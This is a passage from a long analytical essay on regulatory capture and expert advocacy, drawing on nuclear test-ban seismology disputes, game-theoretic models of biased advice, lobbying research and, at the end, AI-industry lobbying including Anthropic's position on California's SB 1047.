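In September 1957 the Livermore laboratory exploded a small bomb called Rainier in a tunnel in Nevada, and for the first time all the radioactive by-products stayed underground. If every country tested this way, fallout would no longer be a reason to stop testing. A complete ban would also have to cover underground tests, which aircraft could not detect, so its supporters had to show that seismologists could detect these explosions from abroad and tell them from earthquakes.

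The AEC first announced that instruments had not detected the Rainier test beyond 250 miles (400 kilometres), which made detection look hopeless. This was a blunder or worse. After an outcry from scientists, it changed the distance to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording from Alaska. Richards and Zavales examined that recording and point out that it shows many other wiggles of similar size in the same 24 hours. The new figure therefore made detection look easier than it was.

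In July and August 1958 scientists from eight countries met in Geneva, at what became known as the Conference of Experts, to decide whether a monitoring system could work. Their only data from an underground nuclear test came from Rainier. They accepted one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station is upwards, while an earthquake's first movement is downwards at some stations.

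The number of stations depended on how small an explosion the system had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events as small as one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which was supposed to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, between 20 and 100 a year.

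The agreement lasted about four months. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, called Hardtack II, and their signals were harder to read than expected. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviet side that the system would work down to about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion.

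By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was close to zero. Romney had assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more; the modern figure is about 7,500. He had also underestimated the network's sensitivity and the strength of the signal from a Soviet explosion. All three errors favoured continued testing, which looks suspicious, but there are also signs of good faith. James Fisk, the neutral head of the American delegation in Geneva, also told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. Romney published his analysis in a journal, and by 1962 a Defense Department research programme had cut the estimated number of larger shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union from 100 a year to 40.

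### Two formulas in Geneva

The experts met again in November 1959 and divided completely by nationality, as described by Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. They could not even agree on the relation between the size of an explosion and the magnitude of its seismic waves. With M for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, the rival formulas were:

American: M = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y

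Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

The logarithm of one is zero, so for a one-kiloton explosion the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as such a test, while the final Soviet estimate was only 3,000.

The Soviet scientists got their higher line partly by leaving out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where a layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves. The layer is real, but leaving out those stations also helped their government's case. The Americans kept every reading, and the statistician John Tukey accused the Soviets of distorting the numbers. The Soviet omission was quite unlike the tobacco industry's selective reporting, because everyone in the room could see which readings each side had kept or dropped.

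A formula that seismologists published for Nevada in 1981 gives a magnitude of 3.92 for one kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the two. For the site where the Soviet Union later did most of its underground testing, the figure is 4.45, so even the Soviet scientists had underestimated how easy their country's tests would be to detect.

Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told the Americans to exaggerate the difficulties. Scientists who wanted to please their governments would have behaved the same way, but so might honest scientists who always gave their own side the benefit of the doubt.

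### The big hole

The argument that most alarmed supporters of a ban came from Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb hangs in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is too low to deform them permanently, and the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that a cavity could weaken them by a factor of up to 300.

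Latter had worked on the idea at Teller's suggestion and openly opposed a ban, so the Soviet delegation treated the theory as sabotage. But Hans Bethe, one of the leading American supporters of a ban, defended the theory alongside him in Geneva. Bethe's support is much stronger evidence that the theory was sound, because he had every reason to look for a flaw, while Latter would probably have presented it whether it was strong or merely respectable.

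The physics was sound, but opponents of a ban overstated its importance. An American panel that reviewed the theory in 1959 thought a tenfold reduction more realistic. The government then planned to test it with a bomb of only 100 tons. It expected to build the cavity in a year for $3.2 million, but by 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun digging. A country trying to cheat would have had to do the same work in secret on a much larger scale. By 1988 nearly all experts agreed that monitors could catch tests above ten kilotons even if the other side tried to hide them, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress on technical questions.

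### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The technical dispute became one about how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory each year. Kennedy wanted eight to ten, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. No seismologist could say how many were enough, because that depended on how much cheating a government was willing to risk. Richards and Zavales think officials repeatedly asked technical experts to settle political questions like this.

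Fallout, meanwhile, had become harder to ignore. Both superpowers tested heavily in 1961 and 1962, and some scientists warned that iodine-131 might make milk unsafe. Tests in the air were also easy to detect, so a ban on them needed no inspectors. After the Cuban missile crisis both leaders wanted an agreement, and in the summer of 1963 their governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty addressed the fallout that campaigners could document, but it still allowed underground tests, which experts could not agree were reliably detectable.

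Kennedy still needed the Senate's approval, and he wanted the military chiefs' support to get it. He agreed to the four safeguards they asked for: a large programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better monitoring. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported the treaty on condition that underground testing was vigorous. John Foster, his counterpart at Livermore, urged the Senate to reject it, and so did Teller, who said that ratification would increase the chances of war. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

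AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg, who was more sympathetic to a ban than his predecessor, thought Kennedy had paid "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a complete ban as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. Testing continued, so detection can't have been the only obstacle. The Soviet Union still refused inspections, and weapons designers still wanted to test new designs.

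### How a constant turned into an accusation

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The limit applied from 1976, although the Senate had not ratified the treaty. In the 1980s the Reagan administration declared that several Soviet tests were "a likely violation". Most seismologists outside government thought the administration had got a correction wrong, and the arithmetic is simple enough to check.

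Seismologists infer yield from magnitude with a formula of this kind:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

They had worked out a and b from tests in Nevada, whose yields they knew. Hot rock lies deep beneath the Nevada site and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, stands on old, cold rock that carries the waves well. A Soviet test therefore produced a larger magnitude than a Nevada test of the same yield. If the difference is d, a Soviet test has a magnitude of a + d + b log₁₀ Y. An analyst who puts that magnitude into the Nevada formula and solves for yield gets:

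apparent yield = Y × 10^(d/b)

With d = 0.35 and b = 0.75, d/b is 0.467 and 10^0.467 is 2.93, so a legal 150-kiloton test looks like a 440-kiloton one.

Published constants give an error at least as large. Richards and Zavales quote m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y for Nevada and m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y for the Soviet site. A 150-kiloton test at the Soviet site would therefore have a magnitude of 6.08, which the Nevada formula converts to about 470 kilotons. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, found m = 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀ Y for the Soviet site. With those constants, the same test would look like about 650 kilotons under the Nevada formula.

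The government was slow to accept the offset and then chose a low value. Jack Evernden, a government geophysicist, had shown with a colleague in the early 1970s that an offset existed. According to Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (1987), officials rejected the finding until 1977, then adopted a correction of 0.2 without ever explaining why. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and Ines Cifuentes argued for about 0.35, and Evernden and Marsh preferred 0.45 for Kazakhstan.

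The two higher figures conflict less than they seem to. Sykes explained that the offset is 0.3 to 0.4 when both bombs are in the same kind of rock, but 0.4 to 0.5 in practice, because most American tests took place in softer rock. The choice mattered a great deal, as the apparent yield of a true 150-kiloton test shows (with b = 0.75):

| Correction subtracted | If the true offset is 0.35 | If the true offset is 0.45 |
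|---|---|---|
| None | 440 kt | 600 kt |
| 0.20 | 240 kt | 320 kt |
| 0.35 | 150 kt | 200 kt |
| 0.45 | 110 kt | 150 kt |

With the official correction, Soviet tests right at the limit would appear to exceed it by a wide margin. But a correction that was too high could hide real violations. If the true offset was 0.35, a correction of 0.45 would make an illegal 200-kiloton test look legal, so people who wanted a ban had a motive to choose a high number.

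The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* made the best case for the administration. It called any correction "at best an educated guess" and proposed comparing Soviet tests at one site with each other, since the same offset applied to all of them. The largest magnitudes there had risen from 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after the limit took effect. The comparison is sound, but it shows only that the later tests were about 3.4 times as large as the earlier ones. Yields could have risen from 150 kilotons to 510, or from 44 to 150, and determining which requires knowing the disputed offset.

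Yield measurements also had random error, so if a country tested at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half its tests would measure slightly above it. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that, depending on the method, about ten of over 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, and that the same method put about as many American tests over it. In *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984), Sykes and Cifuentes used seismic waves that travel along the surface and so avoid most of the hot rock under Nevada. They estimated that the seven largest Soviet tests since 1976 had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons.

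Evernden had his own discovery to defend, and his preferred correction still put five Soviet tests at around 175 kilotons. He and Marsh attributed this to seismological details that nobody had yet demonstrated, an explanation that a supporter of the administration could fairly have called convenient.

A better check came in September 1988, when American experts measured a Soviet explosion on site. The official figures were secret, but a newspaper report that Sykes cites gave two of the measurements as 115 and 122 kilotons. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, applied calibration curves from before the explosion and got 113. With the 1977 correction, the estimate would have been roughly 190 to 250 kilotons. The two governments ratified the treaty in 1990, after agreeing on further measures to verify it.

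Few legislators could have judged a correction of 0.2 magnitude units, and the exact constants the government used were classified. Officials could therefore base an accusation of cheating on a number that critics could not see. They raised the correction several times on the advice of scientific panels, as a government acting in good faith should, though this took about a decade.

### The laboratories and a complete ban

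The weapons laboratories had an obvious interest in continued testing, and their record is mixed. Evernden and Marsh say that in the late 1960s, as seismologists learned to identify smaller explosions, laboratory representatives repeatedly dismissed the progress as irrelevant, arguing that a designer could develop a large weapon without testing above 10 to 20 kilotons. That may have been true, but by that argument better detection would not be enough until it reached very small tests.

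Yet Livermore was also one of the first groups to conclude, from a statistical study, that the Soviet Union was respecting the 150-kiloton limit. Its director told Congress in 1985 that the laboratory had found no evidence of cheating. Accusations of Soviet cheating helped the case against further limits on testing, so this finding went against Livermore's own interest and deserves more weight than anything the laboratory said in favour of testing.

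By then the laboratories' main argument had shifted from detection to reliability. Warheads age, and some designers said that only tests could show whether they still worked. Evernden and Marsh doubted that warheads would necessarily deteriorate under a ban, and cited Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, one of the laboratories.

President Clinton made the laboratories an offer much like Kennedy's when he committed the United States to a complete ban in 1995. He attached a list of safeguards that repeated several of those from 1963. The most important was stockpile stewardship, a programme of computer simulation, laboratory experiments and close inspection of old warheads. The laboratory directors would help certify the weapons each year, and Clinton said he would be prepared to leave the treaty if the government could no longer certify an essential type. The United States signed the treaty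 in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

A country that gives up nuclear testing needs another way to check its weapons, and stewardship met that need. It also secured the laboratories' budgets and made their judgement decisive. Most of the evidence was secret, so outsiders could not easily check that judgement, which left room for information capture.

### How the two camps compare

The campaigners were right that fallout would harm people who would never know it, but Pauling was too confident about damage to later generations. The AEC's reassurances were right for the average person but too strong for children who drank contaminated milk. Supporters of a ban were overconfident about detecting tests in 1958, when they had data from one explosion, and opponents were too pessimistic about it from 1959 onwards. The university seismologists were closer to the truth about the 150-kiloton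 limit than the administration was.

The treatment of evidence varied more within each camp than between them. Bethe defended a theory that hurt his cause, and Livermore reported Soviet compliance. Pauling presented uncertain totals as if they were counted deaths, and officials used a secret correction that they did not justify. Interests were usually obvious, as with the weapons laboratories, but seismologists had a less visible one. The argument over detection raised government spending on their field more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s, so they benefited whichever side was right.

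**Was the policy better than it would otherwise have been?** The 1963 treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, and the fallout campaign probably deserves much of the credit, although the missile crisis did more to bring the two leaders together. Whether the exemption for underground tests was a case of capture depends on whether more testing made the public safer, which can't be settled by seismology. People who think it did will see the safeguards as prudent, while those who think a complete ban was within reach can call the result weak capture, since the treaty was still much better than none. But the laboratories and the military chiefs stated their terms in open hearings, and the senators who voted for the treaty knew what they were accepting.

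## Seven tests for telling good-faith advocacy from capture

The four campaigns left very different records, but an outsider can look for the same signs in each. Seven of these signs are useful enough to serve as tests:

1. **Do the advocates' private and public statements agree?** Tobacco executives publicly denied what their own scientists had accepted in memos.
2. **Could their claims fail, and do they revise them in both directions?** Ozone scientists published the low estimates that weakened their case as well as the high ones that helped it, while no feasible study could have satisfied the tobacco companies.
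3. **Does the rule cost the advocates more than it costs their rivals?** DuPont gave up a large business when it backed an end to CFCs, but it expected few rivals to manage the switch to substitutes, so its sacrifice is weak evidence of good faith.
4. **Do they disclose their funding and ties?** The biologists at Asilomar drafted safety rules without discussing the patent that Stanford had applied for three months earlier.
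5. **Do experts without the same stake agree?** Hans Bethe, who wanted a test ban, defended Albert Latter's theory that a large cavity could muffle a bomb.
6. **Do the rule's technical details follow the claimed harm?** The ozone treaty at first left out HCFCs, which contain chlorine and which the big CFC producers planned to sell.
7. **Can other people correct a mistake, with open data, review dates and rival experts?** Scheduled reviews helped governments tighten the ozone treaty within three years, while American officials took about a decade to fix a correction that made legal Soviet tests look illegal.

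The same tests apply to people who oppose a rule and to what they want instead, which is often no rule at all. A company that lobbies against a safety standard passes the third test only if it would lose ground to its rivals without the standard.

Comparing private and public statements is usually the most revealing test, but also the hardest to apply, because a company's files can stay closed for decades. Legislators who need to decide sooner have to rely mainly on disclosure, outside experts and the text of the rule.

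### How much each sign should count

A sign helps distinguish capture from good faith only if it is more common in one than in the other. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it in a campaign that aims to capture a rule, divided by the probability of seeing it in a good-faith campaign. The observer multiplies the odds of capture by this ratio, as in the passive smoking example.

The following example is illustrative, and its probabilities are invented. An observer starts at even odds and learns that the advocate would profit from the rule. Suppose this is true of 90% of captured campaigns and 60% of honest ones, since people who understand a technology usually have some stake in it. The ratio is 1.5, and the probability of capture rises from 50% to 60%. The observer then learns one more thing:

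| What the observer knows | Odds of capture | Probability of capture |
|---|---|---|
| The advocate profits | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 60% |
| The advocate profits, and internal documents contradict its public claims | 1.5 × 0.4 / 0.02 = 30 | 97% |
| The advocate profits, but supports a rule that costs it more than its rivals | 1.5 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.3 | 23% |

The last row is consistent because an advocate can gain from a rule and still lose ground to competitors. For example, a safety standard might reassure customers and enlarge the whole market, but burden the firm that asked for it more than its competitors.

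Profit is the most common reason to suspect capture and one of the weakest. Carpenter and Moss compare evidence of profit to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before someone murders the father. The police would be right to investigate the son, but no jury should convict him on the quarrel alone. Similarly, a 60% chance of capture justifies asking for the advocate's documents, but not accusing the advocate of fraud.

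The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumed 0.02 chance that an honest organisation's files would contain a contradictory document. That may be too low for a large company, where almost every public statement will have had a critic on the staff. If the chance were 0.1, the probability of capture would be 86%. The observer should therefore look for senior executives denying a fact that their company had acknowledged internally, as the appeals court found in the tobacco case, and not rely on one dissenting chemist.

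The starting odds matter too. Someone who thinks one campaign in ten is captured would raise that estimate to 14% on learning of the profit, and to 77% on reading the documents. People with different starting odds can still agree on how much a piece of evidence should shift their estimates, and discussing that is often more productive than arguing about who is cynical by nature.

Finding no contradiction is evidence against capture only if somebody has looked. If a court has opened the files and found none, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.98, and the probability of capture falls from 60% to 48%. If the files are still closed, the lack of damaging memos is equally likely under both explanations and should not change the estimate. In 1970, when the tobacco companies' files were still closed, an outsider could truthfully have said that no known company memo contradicted the industry's public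 position.

### Signs that come from the same source

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted, because the seven signs are not independent. A company that hides its funding of a research centre will probably also have private memos about the centre and friendly experts on its staff. These three failures may all follow from one decision to conceal. Once an observer has counted the memo, the other two are less surprising under either explanation and should count for less.

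The same mistake can make an advocate look too honest. Suppose five experts endorse a warning, and each endorsement is half as likely under capture as under good faith. If the five worked independently, the odds of capture fall from 1:1 to 1:32, a probability of 3%. If all five relied on one dataset, their endorsements count as roughly one, and the probability is 33%. Before counting endorsements, an outsider should ask where the experts got their data, training and money.

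A safer procedure is to group related signs and give each group one ratio. The result will be rough, but no one can measure these probabilities precisely anyway. The calculation's main use is to show which missing fact would change the answer most.

### What a biased expert can credibly say

Most of the tests are about what advocates do, because a biased expert's unsupported word can convey only limited information. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission* how much a decision-maker can learn from a better-informed adviser who wants a somewhat different outcome.

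In a simple version of their model, a chemical's danger is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. A legislator wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger warrants. An expert knows the danger but wants a rule 10 points stricter than that. The mathematics is the same whether the expert sells a substitute or is more cautious than the public.

The expert cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the legislator believed it, the expert would add 10 points. A legislator who expected this would subtract 10, so the expert would add 20, and so on. But the expert can credibly say "low" or "high". The legislator takes "low" to mean a danger from 0 to 30 and sets the strictness at 15, the middle of that range. "High" means 30 to 100, and the legislator chooses 65.

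The expert now has no reason to lie. If the danger is 20, the expert wants a strictness of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, and so says "low". If the danger is 50, the expert wants 60 and says "high". The dividing line is at 30 because the expert then wants 40, which is halfway between the two possible rules.

If the expert wanted a rule 5 points too strict, they could credibly distinguish three levels of danger, with boundaries at about 13 and 47. If they wanted a rule 25 or more points too strict, they could convey nothing. Sobel and Crawford show under fairly general conditions that communication can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and fixed errors in the proof of one of the main theorems, but the theorem was correct.

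By this reasoning, a legislator should still listen to an expert with a stake in the outcome, but should trust the expert's broad claims more than exact ones. For example, the claim that a technology is dangerous may be believable even if the claim that the safe limit is 12.5 is not. The model also assumes that the legislator knows how large the bias is. Real legislators often don't, which is a good reason to require disclosure.

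Experts can communicate more if they accept a visible cost as well as giving advice. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks studied this idea, and Kartik (2005) builds on their work in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*. This is why it helps to ask whether a rule hurts the advocate. But the advocate's cost has to be judged relative to its competitors' costs. Suppose a rule costs $10 million for a company with $1 billion in sales and $5 million for a competitor with $50 million in sales. The larger company pays twice as much, but it gives up 1% of its sales while its competitor gives up 10%, so it may well come out ahead.

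Experts can also offer evidence that others can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate branch of the theory, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which advisers can withhold information but cannot fake it. A listener to such advisers should ask what they have left out. The policymaker who received five hand-picked studies of passive smoking erred by not asking how many others existed.

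A legislator can also consult several experts. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) finds that, in a model with more than one adviser, the decision-maker still won't learn everything but does well to choose advisers with small, opposite biases. Bethe and Latter had opposite biases, but their biases were not small.

### Lobbyists mostly help their friends

Researchers have found since the 1960s that lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying worked mainly by persuasion, they would spend it on undecided legislators instead. Vote-buying doesn't explain the pattern any better, because there is little point in paying for a vote one already has. The prices also look implausibly low. By one estimate, American farm groups gave about $180 in extra campaign contributions for a vote on the 1985 farm bill.

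Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, offer a better explanation. Legislators care about many issues and have too little time and staff for most of them. A lobbyist specialises in one issue and can supply research, draft amendments, write speeches and report how others are likely to vote. This help reduces the time and staff a sympathetic legislator needs to work on the issue, without changing anybody's mind.

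Help tied to one issue adds more work on that issue than the same amount of general help. Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours and always spends a fifth of its time on clean air. If a lobbyist gave the office 20 hours of general help, it would spend 4 of them on clean air and 16 on other things. If the lobbyist instead matched every hour the office spent on clean air, the office would still spend 20 of its own hours on the issue and get another 20 from the lobbyist. Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying usually resembles this kind of matching grant, because a lobbyist can't introduce a bill and has to work through a legislator's office.

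Frequent meetings between an advocate and a friendly senator are therefore weak evidence of capture, because an honest scientist and a cynical manufacturer would both visit the offices most likely to help them. The theory also explains why think tanks and public interest groups get access without campaign money to offer.

Advocates can also influence policy without deceiving anyone. If one side can supply fifty researchers and the other only two, legislators who favour the first side will get more done, even if every memo is accurate. Voting records would not show much of this effect, because the help changes how hard legislators work rather than how they vote. An investigator would learn more from checking who drafted the amendments.

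Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators can usually tell what a lobbyist wants, because groups take public positions and a lobbyist caught lying soon loses access. This assumption seems reasonable for a trade association but is less safe when a company pays a group that appears to have no connection with it.

### When companies fund independent voices

When an American agency invites comments on a proposed rule, officials will naturally take an argument more seriously if it comes from both a bank and a charity for poor families than if only the bank makes it. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examined whether companies' charitable gifts affect such comments.

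Bertrand and colleagues collected comments submitted from 2003 to 2016 and matched them with tax records of donations by large companies' foundations. The data covered 892 companies that had commented on at least one rule and about 11,000 nonprofits that had both commented and received a grant. The researchers compared each company-nonprofit pair with itself in different years. Comparing funded groups with unfunded ones would prove little, because a drug company tends to give to health charities and both have reason to comment on health rules.

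A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if it had received a donation from that company in the same year or the year before. The figure was 46% in the strictest analysis, which also adjusted for how active each organisation was in each year. In an average year, only 1.75 in every 1,000 nonprofit-company pairs commented on the same rule, and a recent donation added about 1.3 per 1,000. In the strictest analysis, donations made the year after a comment showed no association. This is evidence against shared interests being the whole explanation, because lasting shared interests should produce an association with later donations too.

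After a donation, the pair's comments were also more alike in wording than was usual for that pair, by 6% of a standard deviation. This effect is small and imprecisely estimated. Bertrand and colleagues checked whether the two sides might be using similar words to argue opposite positions. They found no systematic link between donations and how closely the comments matched in tone, and they take this as evidence against that possibility. But a donation that bought a change of position might be expected to bring the tone closer, and the data don't show that either.

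Finally, they looked at the discussion that agencies publish with each final rule. The discussion was 16% of a standard deviation closer to a company's comment when a recent recipient of the company's money had also commented. Controlling for the company's lobbying spending didn't change this result. This shows that officials paid more attention to the company's argument, but they may not have accepted it, because an agency may discuss a comment at length to reject it.

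Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. The worse one is that nonprofits sell their comments. The researchers point to press reports that the Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from a power company and in 2014 filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. The state's regulator cited those comments when it cut energy-saving targets by 90%.

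The milder explanation is that companies find groups that already agree with them and help those groups speak. In 2010, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve poor families' access to credit. The next year both criticised a proposed mortgage rule, and the institute argued that a 20% down payment would stop families from buying homes. A group with that mission might well have made that argument without the grant.

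Even the milder version can mislead a regulator. If a company pays only for sympathetic groups to comment, the regulator hears mostly support and doesn't know that critics couldn't afford to take part. In Yandle's terms, some bootleggers were paying the Baptists' expenses. An executive at Monsanto, a pesticide maker, wrote in a leaked email about "keeping Monsanto in the background so as not to harm the credibility" of information from groups it funded.

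Agreement among outside experts is only as reliable as the disclosure of their funding. In *Biased Advice*, a review of experiments on laypeople, Robertson (2011) concludes that disclosure helps most when an unbiased adviser is also available. Disclosure can do harm when an adviser with a conflict of interest gives sound advice, because people then discount it. A legislature that requires experts to list their funders but has no independent staff to consult may gain very little.

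### Can anyone trust tests drawn from famous cases?

The most obvious objection to these seven tests is that they were drawn from only four cases, all with known outcomes, so they are almost bound to fit those cases. The cases are also unusual. Historians study the tobacco industry's campaign because lawsuits exposed it. A campaign that stayed hidden would not be on the list, and neither would a minor, forgotten false alarm.

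The objection is serious, but outsiders could have seen several of the signs at the time. These included C. C. Little's 1960 testimony that the tobacco industry's research committee had not studied tobacco smoke, Bethe's support for Latter's theory, and the shortage of published data behind the 1977 reassurances about recombinant DNA.

The tests would also have been inconclusive in some cases, as they should be. DuPont would have looked fairly honest in 1975, when it promised to stop production if the evidence required it. An observer would have needed another decade to see how slowly it kept that promise.

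To check the tests properly, researchers would need to choose old campaigns at random, including obscure ones, and ask people to score them using only what was public at the time. A second group could then compare the scores with later science and with any documents that had come out. They would have to avoid diagnosing capture where the industry's interest and the public's merely coincide, a mistake Carpenter and Moss (2013) describe in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*. Without such a trial, the probabilities attached to the tests are informed guesses, and people who use them should show how the answer changes with different guesses.

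### Advocates who game the tests

Once advocates know the tests, they can try to pass them. A company can publish a list of donors that leaves out gifts by its executives, endorse a rule that costs it a trivial amount, or ask for a review date that it expects legislators to ignore. Lawyers can also advise executives not to put doubts in writing. Each tactic makes the corresponding sign less informative. If captured advocates learned to support mildly costly rules, the chance that a captured advocate would support one might rise from 0.1 to 0.3. In the earlier example, such support would then lower the probability of capture only to 47%, instead of 23%.

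Honest experts may also respond to the tests, sometimes in unhelpful ways. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, reported in *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts*, biased experts lied more when decision-makers did not know whether the expert was biased towards one option. Unbiased experts in that situation often recommended the opposite option, because that made them look unbiased. An honest scientist who works for a manufacturer might likewise call for a stricter limit than the evidence supports, to avoid looking like a mouthpiece. Giving experts too much credit for speaking against their own interest would encourage this.

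The best protection is to rely on signs that are hard to fake. A company can easily write a statement of principles, but it will struggle to control measurements made by researchers it doesn't pay, or what its staff say under oath. For the same reason, a public dataset should count for more than a promise to share data. Legislators can also write some of the tests into law. A law that requires disclosure and sets a review date will help even if the advocates who asked for it were insincere.

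### Advocates who fool themselves

Comparing people's private and public statements won't reveal whether they have deceived themselves. An engineer whose career depends on a product may sincerely believe it is safe, and a campaigner whose standing depends on a danger may sincerely believe it is growing. Their emails will match their speeches, so readers of an opened archive can learn that someone didn't lie without learning whether they judged the evidence fairly.

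Money is only one source of such bias. According to Dana and Cain's *Advice versus choice*, even well-meaning advisers often recommend something different from what they would choose for themselves, and they tend to be cautious when they have no financial motive to do otherwise. Opponents of a new rule can fairly argue that experts with nothing to gain from it may still not be neutral, though this doesn't justify dismissing every warning.

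The more useful tests here are whether advocates said in advance what would change their minds, whether they revised their claims when those things happened, and whether people with a different stake reached the same view. Livermore did well by these tests when it reported that the Soviet Union was respecting the test limit. DuPont did worse because its emphasis followed its commercial position.

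Whether an expert is lying or sincere but biased often matters less to a policymaker than it seems, because both kinds of expert supply evidence that leans one way, and the remedy for both is independent checking. It does matter a great deal to a court, or to anyone about to make a public accusation.

### Honest advocates can still ask for bad rules

An advocate's policy may be good or bad whether or not the advocate passes these tests. An expert can be honest, and right about a danger, and still propose a rule that costs more than the harm it would prevent. The policy needs its own estimate of benefits and costs, whoever proposed it.

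Estimating how much the advocates changed requires some idea of what officials would have done without them, and there are several imperfect ways to form one:

- **Compare drafts.** Wells Fargo complained that a proposed rule on speculative trading would make banks check their compliance trade by trade, and regulators changed the wording to rule that out. The sequence suggests influence, but other commenters had made the same complaint, so the change might have happened without Wells Fargo.
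- **Compare places.** Britain faced the same questions about recombinant DNA with trade unionists on its advisory group. Such comparisons are weaker when governments copy each other or answer to the same companies.
- **Compare times.** Bertrand and colleagues looked at the same pairs of organisations with and without a recent donation, then used later donations as a check. An investigator can do something similar with a campaign that began suddenly or ran out of money.
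- **Use old forecasts.** Predictions that officials or journalists made before a campaign started can't have been influenced by how it ended.

If these methods point the same way, the estimate deserves some confidence. If they don't, it is more honest to give a range.

The comparison should also allow for the chance that no rule would have passed. In the example used earlier to define weak capture, an industry weakened a rule and reduced its value to the public from 40 to 15, an apparent loss of 25. But suppose the weakened rule passed because the industry supported it, and the stronger version had only a 30% chance of passing without that support. Holding out for the stronger version would then have been worth 12 on average, less than the 15 the public got. Accepting the weakened rule was a good bargain for the public unless the stronger version's chance of passing was above 37.5%.

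DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol may have been a bargain of this kind, since it made a treaty easier to reach and left out HCFCs. Legislators offered a similar bargain have to guess their odds of getting a better one, and the industry offering it has an incentive to say those odds are poor.

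## Who lobbies on AI risk, and what they stand to gain

Three groups do most of the lobbying on AI risk in the United States. Some developers ask for binding rules, other companies and investors want few rules or one light federal standard, and researchers and nonprofits make up the third group, funded mainly by philanthropic grants. All three have something to gain, so a motive alone does little to distinguish good-faith advocacy from capture. Most of their internal records are not public, so outsiders have to rely on spending reports, positions on particular bills, one leaked draft and a handful of studies.

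Direct lobbying accounts for the smaller part of the money. ChatGPT maker OpenAI, Claude maker Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight's review of disclosures, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

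Far more money has gone into elections. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two main networks are Leading the Future, which favours light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

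### Anthropic's requests for regulation

Anthropic has asked for binding rules more persistently than any other large developer, though not always for strict ones. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. Anthropic objected to letting the state sue before any harm had occurred and to creating a new state agency. After legislators softened the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

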